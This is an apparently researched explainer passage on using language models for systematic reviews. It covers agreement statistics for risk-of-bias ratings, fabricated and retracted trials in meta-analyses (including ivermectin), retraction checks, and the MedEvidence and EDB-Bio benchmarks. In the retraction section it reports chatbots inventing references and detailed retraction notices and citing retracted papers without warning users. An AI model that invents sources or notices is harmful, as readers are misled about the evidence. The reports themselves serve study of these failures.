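Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, has the same form but estimates chance differently. It assumes that raters guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are few when nearly all the ratings fall into one category. With two categories, it puts chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of trials that the raters call high risk. Here π is 0.10, so chance agreement is 0.18:

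AC1 = (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80

On the scale that researchers often use for both measures, a kappa of 0.11 is slight agreement and an AC1 of 0.80 is substantial. Gandhi and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 because kappa can drastically understate agreement when most studies get the same rating. Their concern applies here, since the two raters agree about most trials. But a reviewer who wants to know which trials to distrust would learn little from these ratings, because the raters disagree about 16 of the 18 trials that either one flagged. If Rater B had called no trial high risk, agreement would rise to 90 percent and AC1 to 0.89, while kappa would fall to 0.

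This happens with real models too. Nyrhi and colleagues also report AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered ratings that can give partial credit for near misses. AC2 was 0.17 for ChatGPT o3, 0.23 for DeepSeek, 0.30 for Grok and 0.45 for Gemini. The higher a model's AC2, the fewer high-risk trials it caught. Gemini's score was highest partly because it agreed more often that sound trials were sound, but it caught only 1 of 20 high-risk trials, so it would be a poor choice for finding flawed ones.

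In the PFAS test, GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.20, which counts as poor, and an AC2 of 0.88, which counts as almost perfect. Two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.14 and an AC2 of 0.96 with each other. The human consensus was "low" for 924 of 1,007 ratings, and a program that always answered "low" would have had an AC2 of about 0.98.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports the same AC2, 0.98, for otto-SR on RoB 2. It also reports 0.95 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, which covers observational studies, and 0.74 on QUADAS-2, which covers studies of diagnostic tests. The 0.98 may reflect real skill. The team set the correct ratings by blinded adjudication, as it did for extraction, and no model in the test by Nyrhi and colleagues came close on the same statistic. But if nearly all of otto-SR's trials were low risk, it could have scored 0.98 without identifying any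 biased ones. The number of high-risk trials it caught and missed would show whether that happened, and anyone who publishes an AC2 should include those counts.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The tests differ too much to rank the models by score. Some researchers gave the model a full paper, while others gave it only the methods section or passages chosen by a person. Some compared overall ratings, which a poor rating in one domain can change, and others compared domains one at a time. Only some of the kappas give partial credit for near misses.

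Merging rating categories also raises scores. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, three models matched human RoB 2 ratings on randomisation and selective reporting 93 to 98 percent of the time when the ratings were merged into two categories. The models were much less accurate on the exact ratings.

Xia, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*, also used two categories. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot-v1 each rated 30 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time without assigning treatments, on a modified Newcastle-Ottawa scale. The models were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. All three were least accurate, at 67 to 70 percent, when judging whether the groups had received similar treatment apart from the one under study. Three experts set the correct answers, but they saw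 the models' ratings before settling on a final version, which may have drawn their answers towards the models'.

### Accuracy when experts disagree

Each of these tests treats some group of people as correct. But *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 agreed with a kappa of only 0.16. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, a model that copied the original authors' ratings perfectly would have matched the panel only 54 percent of the time. "Accuracy" in such a test means agreement with one team, including its mistakes. Lai and colleagues found an apparent typing error in a Cochrane review that affected three of one trial's ratings. Some questions, such as how many patients dropped out, do have right answers, and a model can get them wrong. Others depend on conventions, and people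 who settle these in advance agree much more. The two experts in the test by Li and colleagues fixed their criteria first and then agreed on 149 of 161 judgments, although they were using the older and simpler tool. A system could do the same by publishing its conventions, for example that it never assumes an unexplained method was sound.

Researchers could also test a model's ratings against the effects that trials report. The RoB 2 manual describes studies that compare trials within the same meta-analysis to see whether those with a given flaw report different effects from those without it. The same method would work here. If the trials rated high risk report larger benefits than the low-risk trials on the same question, the model's ratings reflect something that distorts results, even where reviewers disagree with them. Such a test would need many meta-analyses, because trials also differ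 for other reasons, but models can rate trials fast enough to make that practical. In the test by Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 2 minutes per trial and the human reviewers took about 32.

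## Removing retracted and fabricated studies

Reviewers answer most of RoB 2's questions from the trial's own report, and they assume that the report is honest. Someone who invents a trial can also invent a computer-generated sequence, a matching placebo and a full set of patient diaries, and reviewers who believe the report will rate the trial low risk in every domain. A fabricated trial can therefore look like better evidence than a real one, such as the migraine trial with no placebo, which got a high-risk rating because its researchers were open about what they did.

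Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) say in *INSPECT-SR* that risk-of-bias tools aren't meant to find false data and don't seem to find it. They call a trial "problematic" if there are serious doubts about its data or findings. The term covers both fraud and honest mistakes bad enough to invalidate the result, because outsiders often can't tell them apart.

A journal can retract a paper it decides is unreliable, but the paper usually stays online with a notice attached. While the journal is still investigating, it can publish an expression of concern.

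### What one false trial does to a grade

Suppose five trials test whether a drug prevents deaths. Each reports a risk ratio, the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it, and reviewers pool the logarithms of these ratios. Four honest trials each found a log risk ratio of −0.05, or about 5 percent fewer deaths. The fifth is a fabrication with a log risk ratio of −0.90, or 59 percent fewer deaths. All five have a standard error of 0.20, so they get equal weight and the pooled result is a plain average:

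With the false trial: (4 × −0.05 − 0.90) / 5 = −0.22, with a standard error of 0.20 / √5 = 0.089

Without it: (4 × −0.05) / 4 = −0.05, with a standard error of 0.20 / √4 = 0.10

The last column shows the results as deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, assuming 100 of them would die without the drug. Negative numbers again mean extra deaths.

| Trials pooled | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
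|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) | 20 (4 to 33) |
| Four honest trials | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.16) | 5 (−16 to 22) |

If the claim is that the drug prevents some deaths, the five-trial interval supports it, so raters would not lower the grade for imprecision. They would probably lower it one level for inconsistency, because the false trial's interval (0.27 to 0.60) does not overlap those of the genuine trials (0.64 to 1.41). If they found no other fault, the answer would be "moderate certainty that the drug saves lives".

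Without the false trial, the studies agree perfectly, but the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a real harm. Raters would probably lower the grade two levels for imprecision. The answer would then give little or no difference as the best estimate, with low certainty.

This calculation assumes that the drug has the same effect in every trial. A random-effects model, which lets the effect vary, would widen the five-trial interval to 0.58–1.12. The estimate would still be 0.80 but would no longer be statistically significant.

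Risk-of-bias ratings can increase a fabricated trial's influence. If the genuine trials report that patients knew what they were taking, and the fabricated one describes a perfect placebo, reviewers who keep only low-risk trials will be left with the fabricated one and a risk ratio of 0.41.

### Ivermectin

Many people took ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, for COVID-19. A trial led by Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt seemed to show that it cut deaths by more than 90 percent, according to Nature's *Flawed ivermectin preprint highlights challenges of COVID drug studies* (2021). The results appeared in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. The server that hosted it, Research Square, withdrew it on 14 July 2021 over "ethical concerns", after Jack Lawrence, a medical student, and others had reported signs of plagiarism and data manipulation. Elgazzar said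 he got no chance to defend the work first.

By then, reviewers had pooled the trial with others. In a letter reprinted by Medical Brief, Lawrence and his colleagues wrote that the trial supplied more than 10 percent of the overall effect in at least two major meta-analyses. The journal that had published one meta-analysis, by Andrew Hill and colleagues, called the trial's data fraudulent in a notice. Hill's team agreed to retract the paper and submit a version without the trial, according to Retraction Watch's *ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021).

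Published grades gave readers little protection. A June 2021 meta-analysis, which MDedge quotes, reported "moderate-certainty evidence" that large reductions in COVID-19 deaths were possible. It cited another trial whose authors later asked for a retraction, saying they had analysed a file made for training a research assistant. A different review, which i-Base's *Reviews of ivermectin for COVID-19* summarises, rated the evidence on deaths as very low. A chatbot asked to look up an expert grade could have returned either grade.

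Another prominent review, by Pierre Kory and colleagues, also included the Elgazzar trial. The review's journal issued an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch's *ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) reproduces. Kory's team re-ran the analysis without the trial and said the results hardly changed. But *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* found that they had also added three new studies and dropped another without saying so. Because the re-analysis changed several things at once, readers can't learn from it what the Elgazzar trial contributed.

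Later reviewers checked the trials for signs of fraud and other integrity problems. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) used RoB 2, checked raw data where they could get it, and rated one of four prevention trials as potentially fraudulent. Cochrane's reviewers wrote their own integrity checklist and applied it before judging risk of bias. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that the checklist led Cochrane to exclude more than 40 percent of the candidate trials in its first update, which found no clear effect on deaths. Larger trials have since reported results. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a meta-analysis of 40 trials, found no significant effect on mortality, with a risk ratio of 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18)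 after excluding trials at high risk of bias.

### How often retracted trials change results

The largest study of this problem is VITALITY, by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. The team found 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. It reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses in these reviews and ran each one again without the retracted trials:

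| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Meta-analyses of few studies changed most. In 5 percent of the affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so nothing was left to pool.

These figures show how much the results depended on the retracted trials, but they don't directly measure how much false data distorted those results. Removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can change its result, and the study has no comparison with removing sound trials. Statistical significance changed about as often when journals had retracted trials for data problems (15.7 percent) as when they had retracted them for other reasons (16.0 percent). Some of the change probably comes from having fewer trials.

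Xu and colleagues also say that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that appeared in a meta-analysis. It excludes the other 1,018, which contaminated no reviews.

The team then looked at the 68 reviews whose conclusions had changed most and found 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from them. *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a response from readers of the BMJ, warns against treating this chain as a direct measure of harm. Indeed, in one of the study's own examples, the guideline cited a contaminated review on nausea after surgery but did not use the affected result. In other cases, advice did change. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed a recommendation on the fetal pillow, a device for some caesarean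 births, after a journal retracted a trial of it.

Many reviewers could have avoided the problem by checking for retractions. Of the 847 reviews, 38 percent came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. The rest came out before the retractions, and the median trial stayed in the literature for 21 months before its journal retracted it. Mo and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers corrected only 5 percent of affected reviews.

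Paper mills, which sell fake manuscripts or places on an author list, are adding to the number of fabricated studies. They produced 172 of VITALITY's 1,330 trials, all from 2011 or later. Mo and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 400,000 papers from the past two decades closely resemble known paper-mill products. The estimate is based on similar wording, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof. It also covers all kinds of papers, so it can't be used to calculate the share of clinical trials that came from paper mills.

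Invented references are a separate problem from fabricated trials. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers and preprints from 2025 contain at least 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Such a reference has no data to pool, and a system can catch it by searching for the paper and not finding it. A fabricated trial is harder to catch because it has a web page, appears in a real journal and reports numbers that can be pooled in a meta-analysis.

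### How a false trial reaches an AI answer

A model may have learned the trial's result during training, before or after the retraction. A search may bring up the paper, perhaps in an old copy with no retraction notice. Or the system may cite a review that pooled the trial. The trial itself would then not be among the system's sources, so checking them for retractions would miss it.

Models seem to learn the findings of retracted papers better than they learn about the retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18 percent as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent. Even when they correctly identified a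 retraction, they usually gave wrong reasons. They called sound papers retracted in only about 0.1 percent of usable answers, but some of those answers included a detailed, invented retraction notice.

A system with web access can find the right answer, but it still has to look for it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that search ranks papers by relevance to the question, and that a system can't discount a retracted paper if the retrieved text doesn't give its status. A question phrased around a claim ("Does this drug prevent deaths?") also tends to match abstracts that support the claim.

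Three tests from 2025 show how often chatbots and research tools relied on retracted papers and how often they warned the user. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 93 questions, each based on the conclusion of a retracted stem-cell paper. Another team asked ChatGPT about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, according to an article that beSpacific reposted. MIT Technology Review then asked four research tools questions based on the same 21 papers.

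| Tool | Retracted papers in the test | Answers that used them | Answers that warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 93 on stem cells | 74 | 46 or 47 |
| Grok 3 | 93 on stem cells | 69 | 32 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 93 on stem cells | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 21 on imaging | 5 | 3 |
| Elicit | 21 on imaging | 5 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 21 on imaging | 11 | 0 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 21 on imaging | 17 | 0 |
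| Consensus | 21 on imaging | 18 | 0 |

A low number in the third column is not always good news. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper because it made up references in 82 of its 93 answers. The stem-cell questions also pushed the chatbots towards the retracted papers, by asking which study had reached a given conclusion, so the rates of use there are higher than ordinary questions would produce. (The text of that paper also gives a lower count, 53, for Grok 3.)

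Whether a model warns about a retraction depends on what the user asks for. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall et al. (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 gave the paper a high score.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, using a more natural sequence of questions. They asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the retracted paper, and finally whether the journal had retracted it, and why. In the first two steps, the tools presented between 2 (Microsoft Copilot) and 8 (SciSpace) of the papers without a warning. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, giving five correct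 answers for 8 of the papers. The three tools marketed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. OpenEvidence, analysed separately, did well on overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers. Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools, and a tool could pass the first two steps just by not finding the paper.

Chatbots are also poor at spotting retracted papers in a reference list. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers: 50 retracted and 50 sound ones by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Joachim Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared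 with about 4.5 percent of the papers by the other J. Boldts. His reputation seems to have partly influenced the chatbots' answers.

Most of these results are for systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and some companies have since added retraction data. But the problem persisted in October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on two topics. It recommended a retracted paper each time, including one that the journal had withdrawn nine years earlier. Two examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

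### Checks that a system can run

The simplest check is to compare the identifier of every paper in an answer with the Retraction Watch Database, which lists more than 55,000 retractions. Ordinary software can do this without a language model. Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for papers, bought the database in 2023 and lets anyone download it. The software should run the check each time a user asks a question, because a stored copy of a paper may predate its retraction. PDFs that users upload need the same check. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, aarontay points out that these can go unchecked.

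If the answer relies on a review, the system also has to check every trial that the review pooled. If it finds a retracted trial, it can remove that trial and repeat the calculation, changing nothing else. The published grade then no longer describes the evidence, so the system should report that the grade predates the retraction and should not apply the experts' grade to its own new estimate.

A database can't list a false trial that no journal has retracted. For those, reviewers can use INSPECT-SR, which Wilkinson and colleagues developed with a large international group of experts. It has 21 checks in four domains:

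- Notices: whether this paper, or others by the same team, has a retraction or an expression of concern (3 checks).
- Conduct: for example, whether the team registered the trial in time and could plausibly have recruited so many patients (5 checks).
- Text and figures: whether any of them are copied or manipulated (2 checks).
- Results: for example, whether the dropout numbers are believable and the totals add up (11 checks).

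Reviewers rate each domain, and then the trial, as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". They should do this before they extract data or judge risk of bias. No formula turns the answers into a rating. Reviewers exclude trials with serious concerns, though that rating is not an accusation of fraud. They run the analysis with and without trials that raise some concerns.

In user testing, people took a median of 45 minutes to check each trial. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend two independent reviewers, so a review of 20 trials would take roughly 30 hours of work. A funded project is exploring whether language models can help, but no published test yet shows how well they apply the checks.

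Simple software can already run some numerical checks for fabricated data. The GRIM test checks whether an average is possible. If 20 patients each report a whole number of migraine days, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. If a paper reports 3.47, the figure is either a mistake or invented. The test catches fewer errors in larger groups, and none with 100 patients, because every average to two decimal places is then possible. The Carlisle method checks whether the groups in a trial differed at the start by about as much as chance would produce. In an analysis of 5,087 trials, it flagged about 1.6 percent of those that journals had not retracted. A forger who generates realistic patient data and calculates the averages correctly will pass both tests.

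Individual patient records are much harder to fake, because a checker can look for signs such as repeated blocks of values. Mo and colleagues describe an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined such records for 153 submitted trials. The editors found false data in 44 percent and fabricated data in 26 percent. Those rates come from submissions to one journal and can't be extended to published trials in general, but they suggest how much false data can go unnoticed in a summary. A system can't demand records from researchers, so a person has to ask for them. The system can at least mention in its answer when a result depends on a trial whose records nobody outside the research team has seen.

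Asking a general model to spot bad papers is not a substitute. When Thelwall gave the same three models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether the methods contained clear errors, they reported such errors in 58 to nearly 100 percent of each journal's articles. A spot check of 30 found only two plausible cases, while some of the alleged errors were wrong and others were trivial.

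Citing a retracted paper is also a weak sign that a paper will itself be retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted 0.27 percent of those that cited one already retracted paper, almost eight times the 0.035 percent for those that cited none. But a filter that flagged every paper citing a retracted one would have missed 84 percent of the later retractions, and more than 99 percent of the papers it flagged would not have been retracted.

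Mo and colleagues, who include two of otto-SR's lead authors, want AI to decide which trials people examine first, and people to decide which to exclude. AI could choose by repeating the meta-analysis with each trial left out in turn. In the five-trial example, leaving out the false fifth trial moves the risk ratio from 0.80 to 0.95, while leaving out any other trial moves it only to 0.77. The results don't show whether the fifth trial is a fraud or an honest outlier, but they do show which trial to spend the 45 minutes examining.

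## Rating a body of studies that disagree

Careful, honest trials of the same treatment can have different results because their settings differ and chance affects every result. After reviewers have judged each trial and removed any false ones, they have to rate the remaining trials together, using fixed rules for some of the work and judgment for the rest.

### A worked rating

A Cochrane review of oral cholera vaccines includes two large randomised trials that followed people for two years after two doses of the vaccine Shanchol. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, reproduce the reviewers' analysis:

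| Trial | People (vaccine, placebo) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Log risk ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya 2013 | 30,532, 33,466 | 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) | −1.43 | 0.11 |
| Qadri 2015 | 53,170, 51,372 | 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) | −0.60 | 0.15 |

The vaccine worked in both trials, but it prevented 76 percent of cases in one and 45 percent in the other.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, reviewers pool the log risk ratios, weighting each by its precision as in the steroid example, and get −1.14. They then square each trial's distance from that average and add up the squares, again weighted by precision:

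Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = 82.6 × 0.29² + 44.4 × 0.54² = 19.9

If chance alone separated two trials, Q would average 1. Statisticians call the excess, as a share of Q, I²:

I² = (19.9 − 1) / 19.9 = 95%

So about 95 percent of the variation between these trials reflects real differences between them. A random-effects model allows for such differences by adding their estimated variance, τ² (0.33 here), to each trial's own:

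wᵢ = 1 / (standard error² + τ²)

The two trials then get almost equal weight, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81). A fixed-effect model, which assumes the vaccine has the same effect in both places, would give 0.32 (0.27 to 0.38).

The table rates two claims about the vaccine. It assumes that reviewers found no serious flaws in either trial.

| Step | "Prevents some cholera" | "Prevents at least half of cases" | Rule or judgment |
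|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High | Rule |
| Risk of bias | Keep | Keep | Judgment |
| Inconsistency | Keep, or lower one level | Lower one level | Judgment, informed by I² |
| Imprecision | Keep | Keep, or lower one level | Rule, once reviewers have chosen a threshold and a model |
| Indirectness | Keep | Keep | Judgment |
| Publication bias | Keep | Keep | Judgment |
| Final grade | High or moderate | Moderate or low | |

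Inconsistency is the hardest step. Both trials found a benefit, with intervals entirely below 1, but the size of the benefit differed. A reviewer could reasonably keep the rating for "prevents some cholera" at high, or lower it because a vaccine with such different results in two places might do much worse in a third. The case for lowering the rating is stronger for "at least half", because one trial's result is well above 50 percent and the other's is below it.

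The random-effects interval runs from 84 percent fewer cases to 19 percent fewer. This supports the claim that cases fall by some amount but not the claim that they fall by at least half, so the rule is to lower the stronger claim's grade for imprecision. But the interval is that wide only because the random-effects model already includes the disagreement between the trials. Every value in the fixed-effect interval is a reduction of at least half. A reviewer who lowers the grade for both inconsistency and imprecision may be counting the same disagreement twice.

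The review's Shanchol trials took place in India and Bangladesh, so they are more direct evidence about people who live where cholera is common than about a tourist from Norway. Two trials are too few to show whether studies are missing, but a trial this large would be hard to leave unpublished without anyone noticing.

Cochrane's reviewers concluded with moderate certainty that two doses reduce cholera at two years. They rated the one-year and five-year results as high certainty, so they probably lowered the two-year rating because results varied between the trials.

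Ordinary software can do all the arithmetic and apply the rules. But the judgments still change each claim's rating by a level, and a language model that rates evidence has to make them or ask someone who can.

### Giving models the reviewers' studies

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, to test whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions from the same studies. A question might ask how the risk of cholera compares between people given a vaccine and people given a placebo. The model gets the abstract or full text of each relevant study and chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

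Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) published the final version under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with results for 25 models. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4 percent of answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4 percent. Clinicians working under a time limit did better, but none reached 75 percent. Models trained to reason did not consistently beat other models, and extra training on medical text usually made models worse.

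The models were less accurate when the reviewers were less certain. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they seldom gave. In one example, two trials of early versus delayed HIV treatment in patients with a fungal infection counted cases of a dangerous inflammatory reaction. One trial found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk with early treatment, so the model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people diagnosing the reaction, a rather subjective judgment, knew which treatment each patient had received.

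Models also reported "no difference" when the effect was uncertain. A trial of COVID-19 testing in schools gave a rate ratio of 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22) for daily testing compared with isolating at home. DeepSeek V3 concluded that daily testing made no difference to infections, but that interval allows for anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. The reviewers also noted that many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither problem. It also used a figure for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

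Other errors came from vote counting, which means counting how many studies found an effect and how many did not. Three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR, and none found a significant difference in survival. The model answered "no difference", but each trial was too small to detect the effect on its own. When the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21 percent higher with continuous chest compressions (1 to 46 percent).

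Disagreement between studies seems to make the task harder. DeepSeek V3 got 92 percent of answers right when every study supported the reviewers' conclusion on its own, and 41 percent when none did. But the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers decided whether a study supported the conclusion by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. A model that gets the right answer from each study separately will probably get it from all of them together. Disagreement also can't be the whole problem, because no model reached 60 percent on questions with only one study.

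The models' lack of scepticism may be partly due to missing information. The benchmark has the full text of only 114 of its 329 articles, and abstracts rarely mention details such as who assessed the outcome. Stronger models usually did better with full texts, but the school trial shows that access to the paper isn't enough.

MedEvidence also doesn't directly test grading. If reviewers wrote that a drug "may reduce" pain, the correct answer is "lower", the same as it would be if they had been certain. A model can therefore earn full marks without identifying how weak the evidence is. Almost all of the models tested date from April 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

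### Telling a model to grade the evidence

Telling models to consider the quality of the studies doesn't reliably make them more accurate. When Polzak and colleagues tried it, DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20 percent and several other strong models also got worse, while the five weakest improved. Even with the instruction, models were less accurate when the evidence was less certain.

The prompt told the model to act as the author of a Cochrane review and worked in two stages:

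1. For each article, the model summarised the study's design and population, gave it a level from a table, and suggested a possible answer to the question.
2. The model then answered the question from its own summaries.

This differs from GRADE in ways that may explain the poor results. The table mostly ranks types of study, from reviews of consistent randomised trials down to expert opinion. Most trials in a Cochrane review would get similar levels, so the levels would do little to separate strong evidence from weak. The prompt also asked the model for an answer from each article before it considered the articles together, which encourages vote counting. In the second stage, the model no longer had the original text, so it could not look up a number it had left out.

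This prompt did not help in the experiment, but one that followed GRADE more closely might. For the cholera trials, such a prompt would have the model get the pooled result and I² from a calculator, then answer GRADE's five questions about the two trials as a group.

### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests much newer models on a different task. In its benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model receives a biological hypothesis and up to 16 experimental results, then estimates the probability that another, unseen experiment supports the hypothesis.

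One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes experiments in which the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cancer line and raised it in a skin cancer line, both by statistically significant amounts. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis. Other questions are about which genes cancer cells need to survive and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

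The researchers report AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks supported hypotheses above unsupported ones, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported). A lower Brier score is better. Half of the test hypotheses are supported, and a program that always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency |
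|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 50.0% | 0.250 | 0 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73.7% | 0.288 | 26 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.2% | 0.277 | 24 points |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 77.3% | 0.193 | 3 points |
| Ibis0, classifier | 82.0% | 0.177 | 7 points |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 were moderately good at telling which hypotheses were more likely, but their probabilities were so far off that giving every hypothesis the same probability scored better. Most of their probabilities were too low, which the researchers call underconfidence.

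The researchers made Ibis0, a set of models, by training Qwen3, an open-weight model, on 96,000 of these problems. Their scoring rules reward a model for reporting the probability it actually assigns to a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 70 percent chance of being right. A model that answers 70 percent gets an average Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it answers 100 percent, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Any answer other than 70 percent gives an average penalty above 0.21.

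The training did not carry over well to new subjects. A classifier trained on two of the three subjects and tested on the third kept 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. A model trained this way on cancer cells would probably need new training before it could weigh vaccine trials.

All nine researchers work for Edison Scientific, which develops AI systems for research, including Ibis0. The company therefore has a commercial interest in a benchmark on which its model beats Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It has released the data, code and trained models, so others can check the results. The comparison also favours Ibis0 because its training problems had the same even split as the test. Much of the original gap came from how the models scaled their probabilities. After the researchers used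 known answers to rescale every model's probabilities, Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved to 0.200 and the Ibis0 classifier's to 0.171, so Ibis0 still led.

### The weight of evidence

A model may end up with a poor probability because it started in the wrong place or because it misread the evidence. To separate these, the researchers use the weight of evidence, which measures how far a result moves a model, whatever its starting point:

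w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The strength of evidence can be measured in decibans, and 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10. Two models can rate a result at the same 10 decibans and still reach different probabilities. A model that started at 50 percent moves to 91 percent, while one that started at 9 percent moves to 50 percent.

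The researchers then checked whether the models moved by the right amount. If a model moves by 10 decibans after certain results, the odds that its hypothesis is supported should be ten times as high as after results that barely moved it. All the models moved too far on average. Qwen3 without training or reasoning moved about eight times too far, measured in decibans. One version of Ibis0 was close to the right amount, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell in between. Random variation in the models' answers exaggerates these figures somewhat, because a model that gives a slightly different number each time appears to react to the results even when it doesn't.

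Models also misjudged which results mattered. Biologists had ranked the evidence by how directly it related to the hypothesis. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect on all genes, which give little information about any one gene. All the models gave too little weight to evidence from other drugs that work in the same way. GRADE raters would treat both as questions of indirectness.

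### Why one test finds overconfidence and the other underconfidence

MedEvidence finds models overconfident and EDB-Bio finds them underconfident, but the two papers define these terms differently. In MedEvidence, a model is overconfident if it picks a definite answer when the reviewers were unsure. In EDB-Bio, a model is underconfident if the probabilities it gives to hypotheses are too low. Suppose a model gives each hypothesis in a group a 5 percent chance, and 40 percent of them turn out to be supported. The model is underconfident by EDB-Bio's definition, even though it was too confident that the hypotheses were false.

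The low probabilities may partly come from how the researchers built the test. In the source data, only about 9 percent of the drug measurements and 10 percent of the gene-survival measurements are positive, but the researchers chose hypotheses so that half would be supported. If a model's starting estimates reflected the fact that most such hypotheses fail, they would be low, which would be right in a real laboratory.

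Claude Opus 5's results fit this explanation. Its average gap was 33 points on drugs and 31 on gene survival, but only 8 on genetic variants, where the source is a catalogue of published associations and positive results are common. But when the researchers told models to start from 50 percent, calibration improved only modestly and the models got worse at ranking the hypotheses, so the even split is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

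EDB-Bio's results on the weight of evidence are closer to what MedEvidence measures, and in both tests models treat individual findings as more conclusive than they are. The tests still differ a good deal, because EDB-Bio gives models short records with the statistics laid out, while MedEvidence gives them papers and abstracts to interpret.

A developer therefore can't fix a model by lowering all its probabilities. That might help with a weak trial of a new treatment, but it would worsen the model's errors on EDB-Bio.

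### Automating the grade itself

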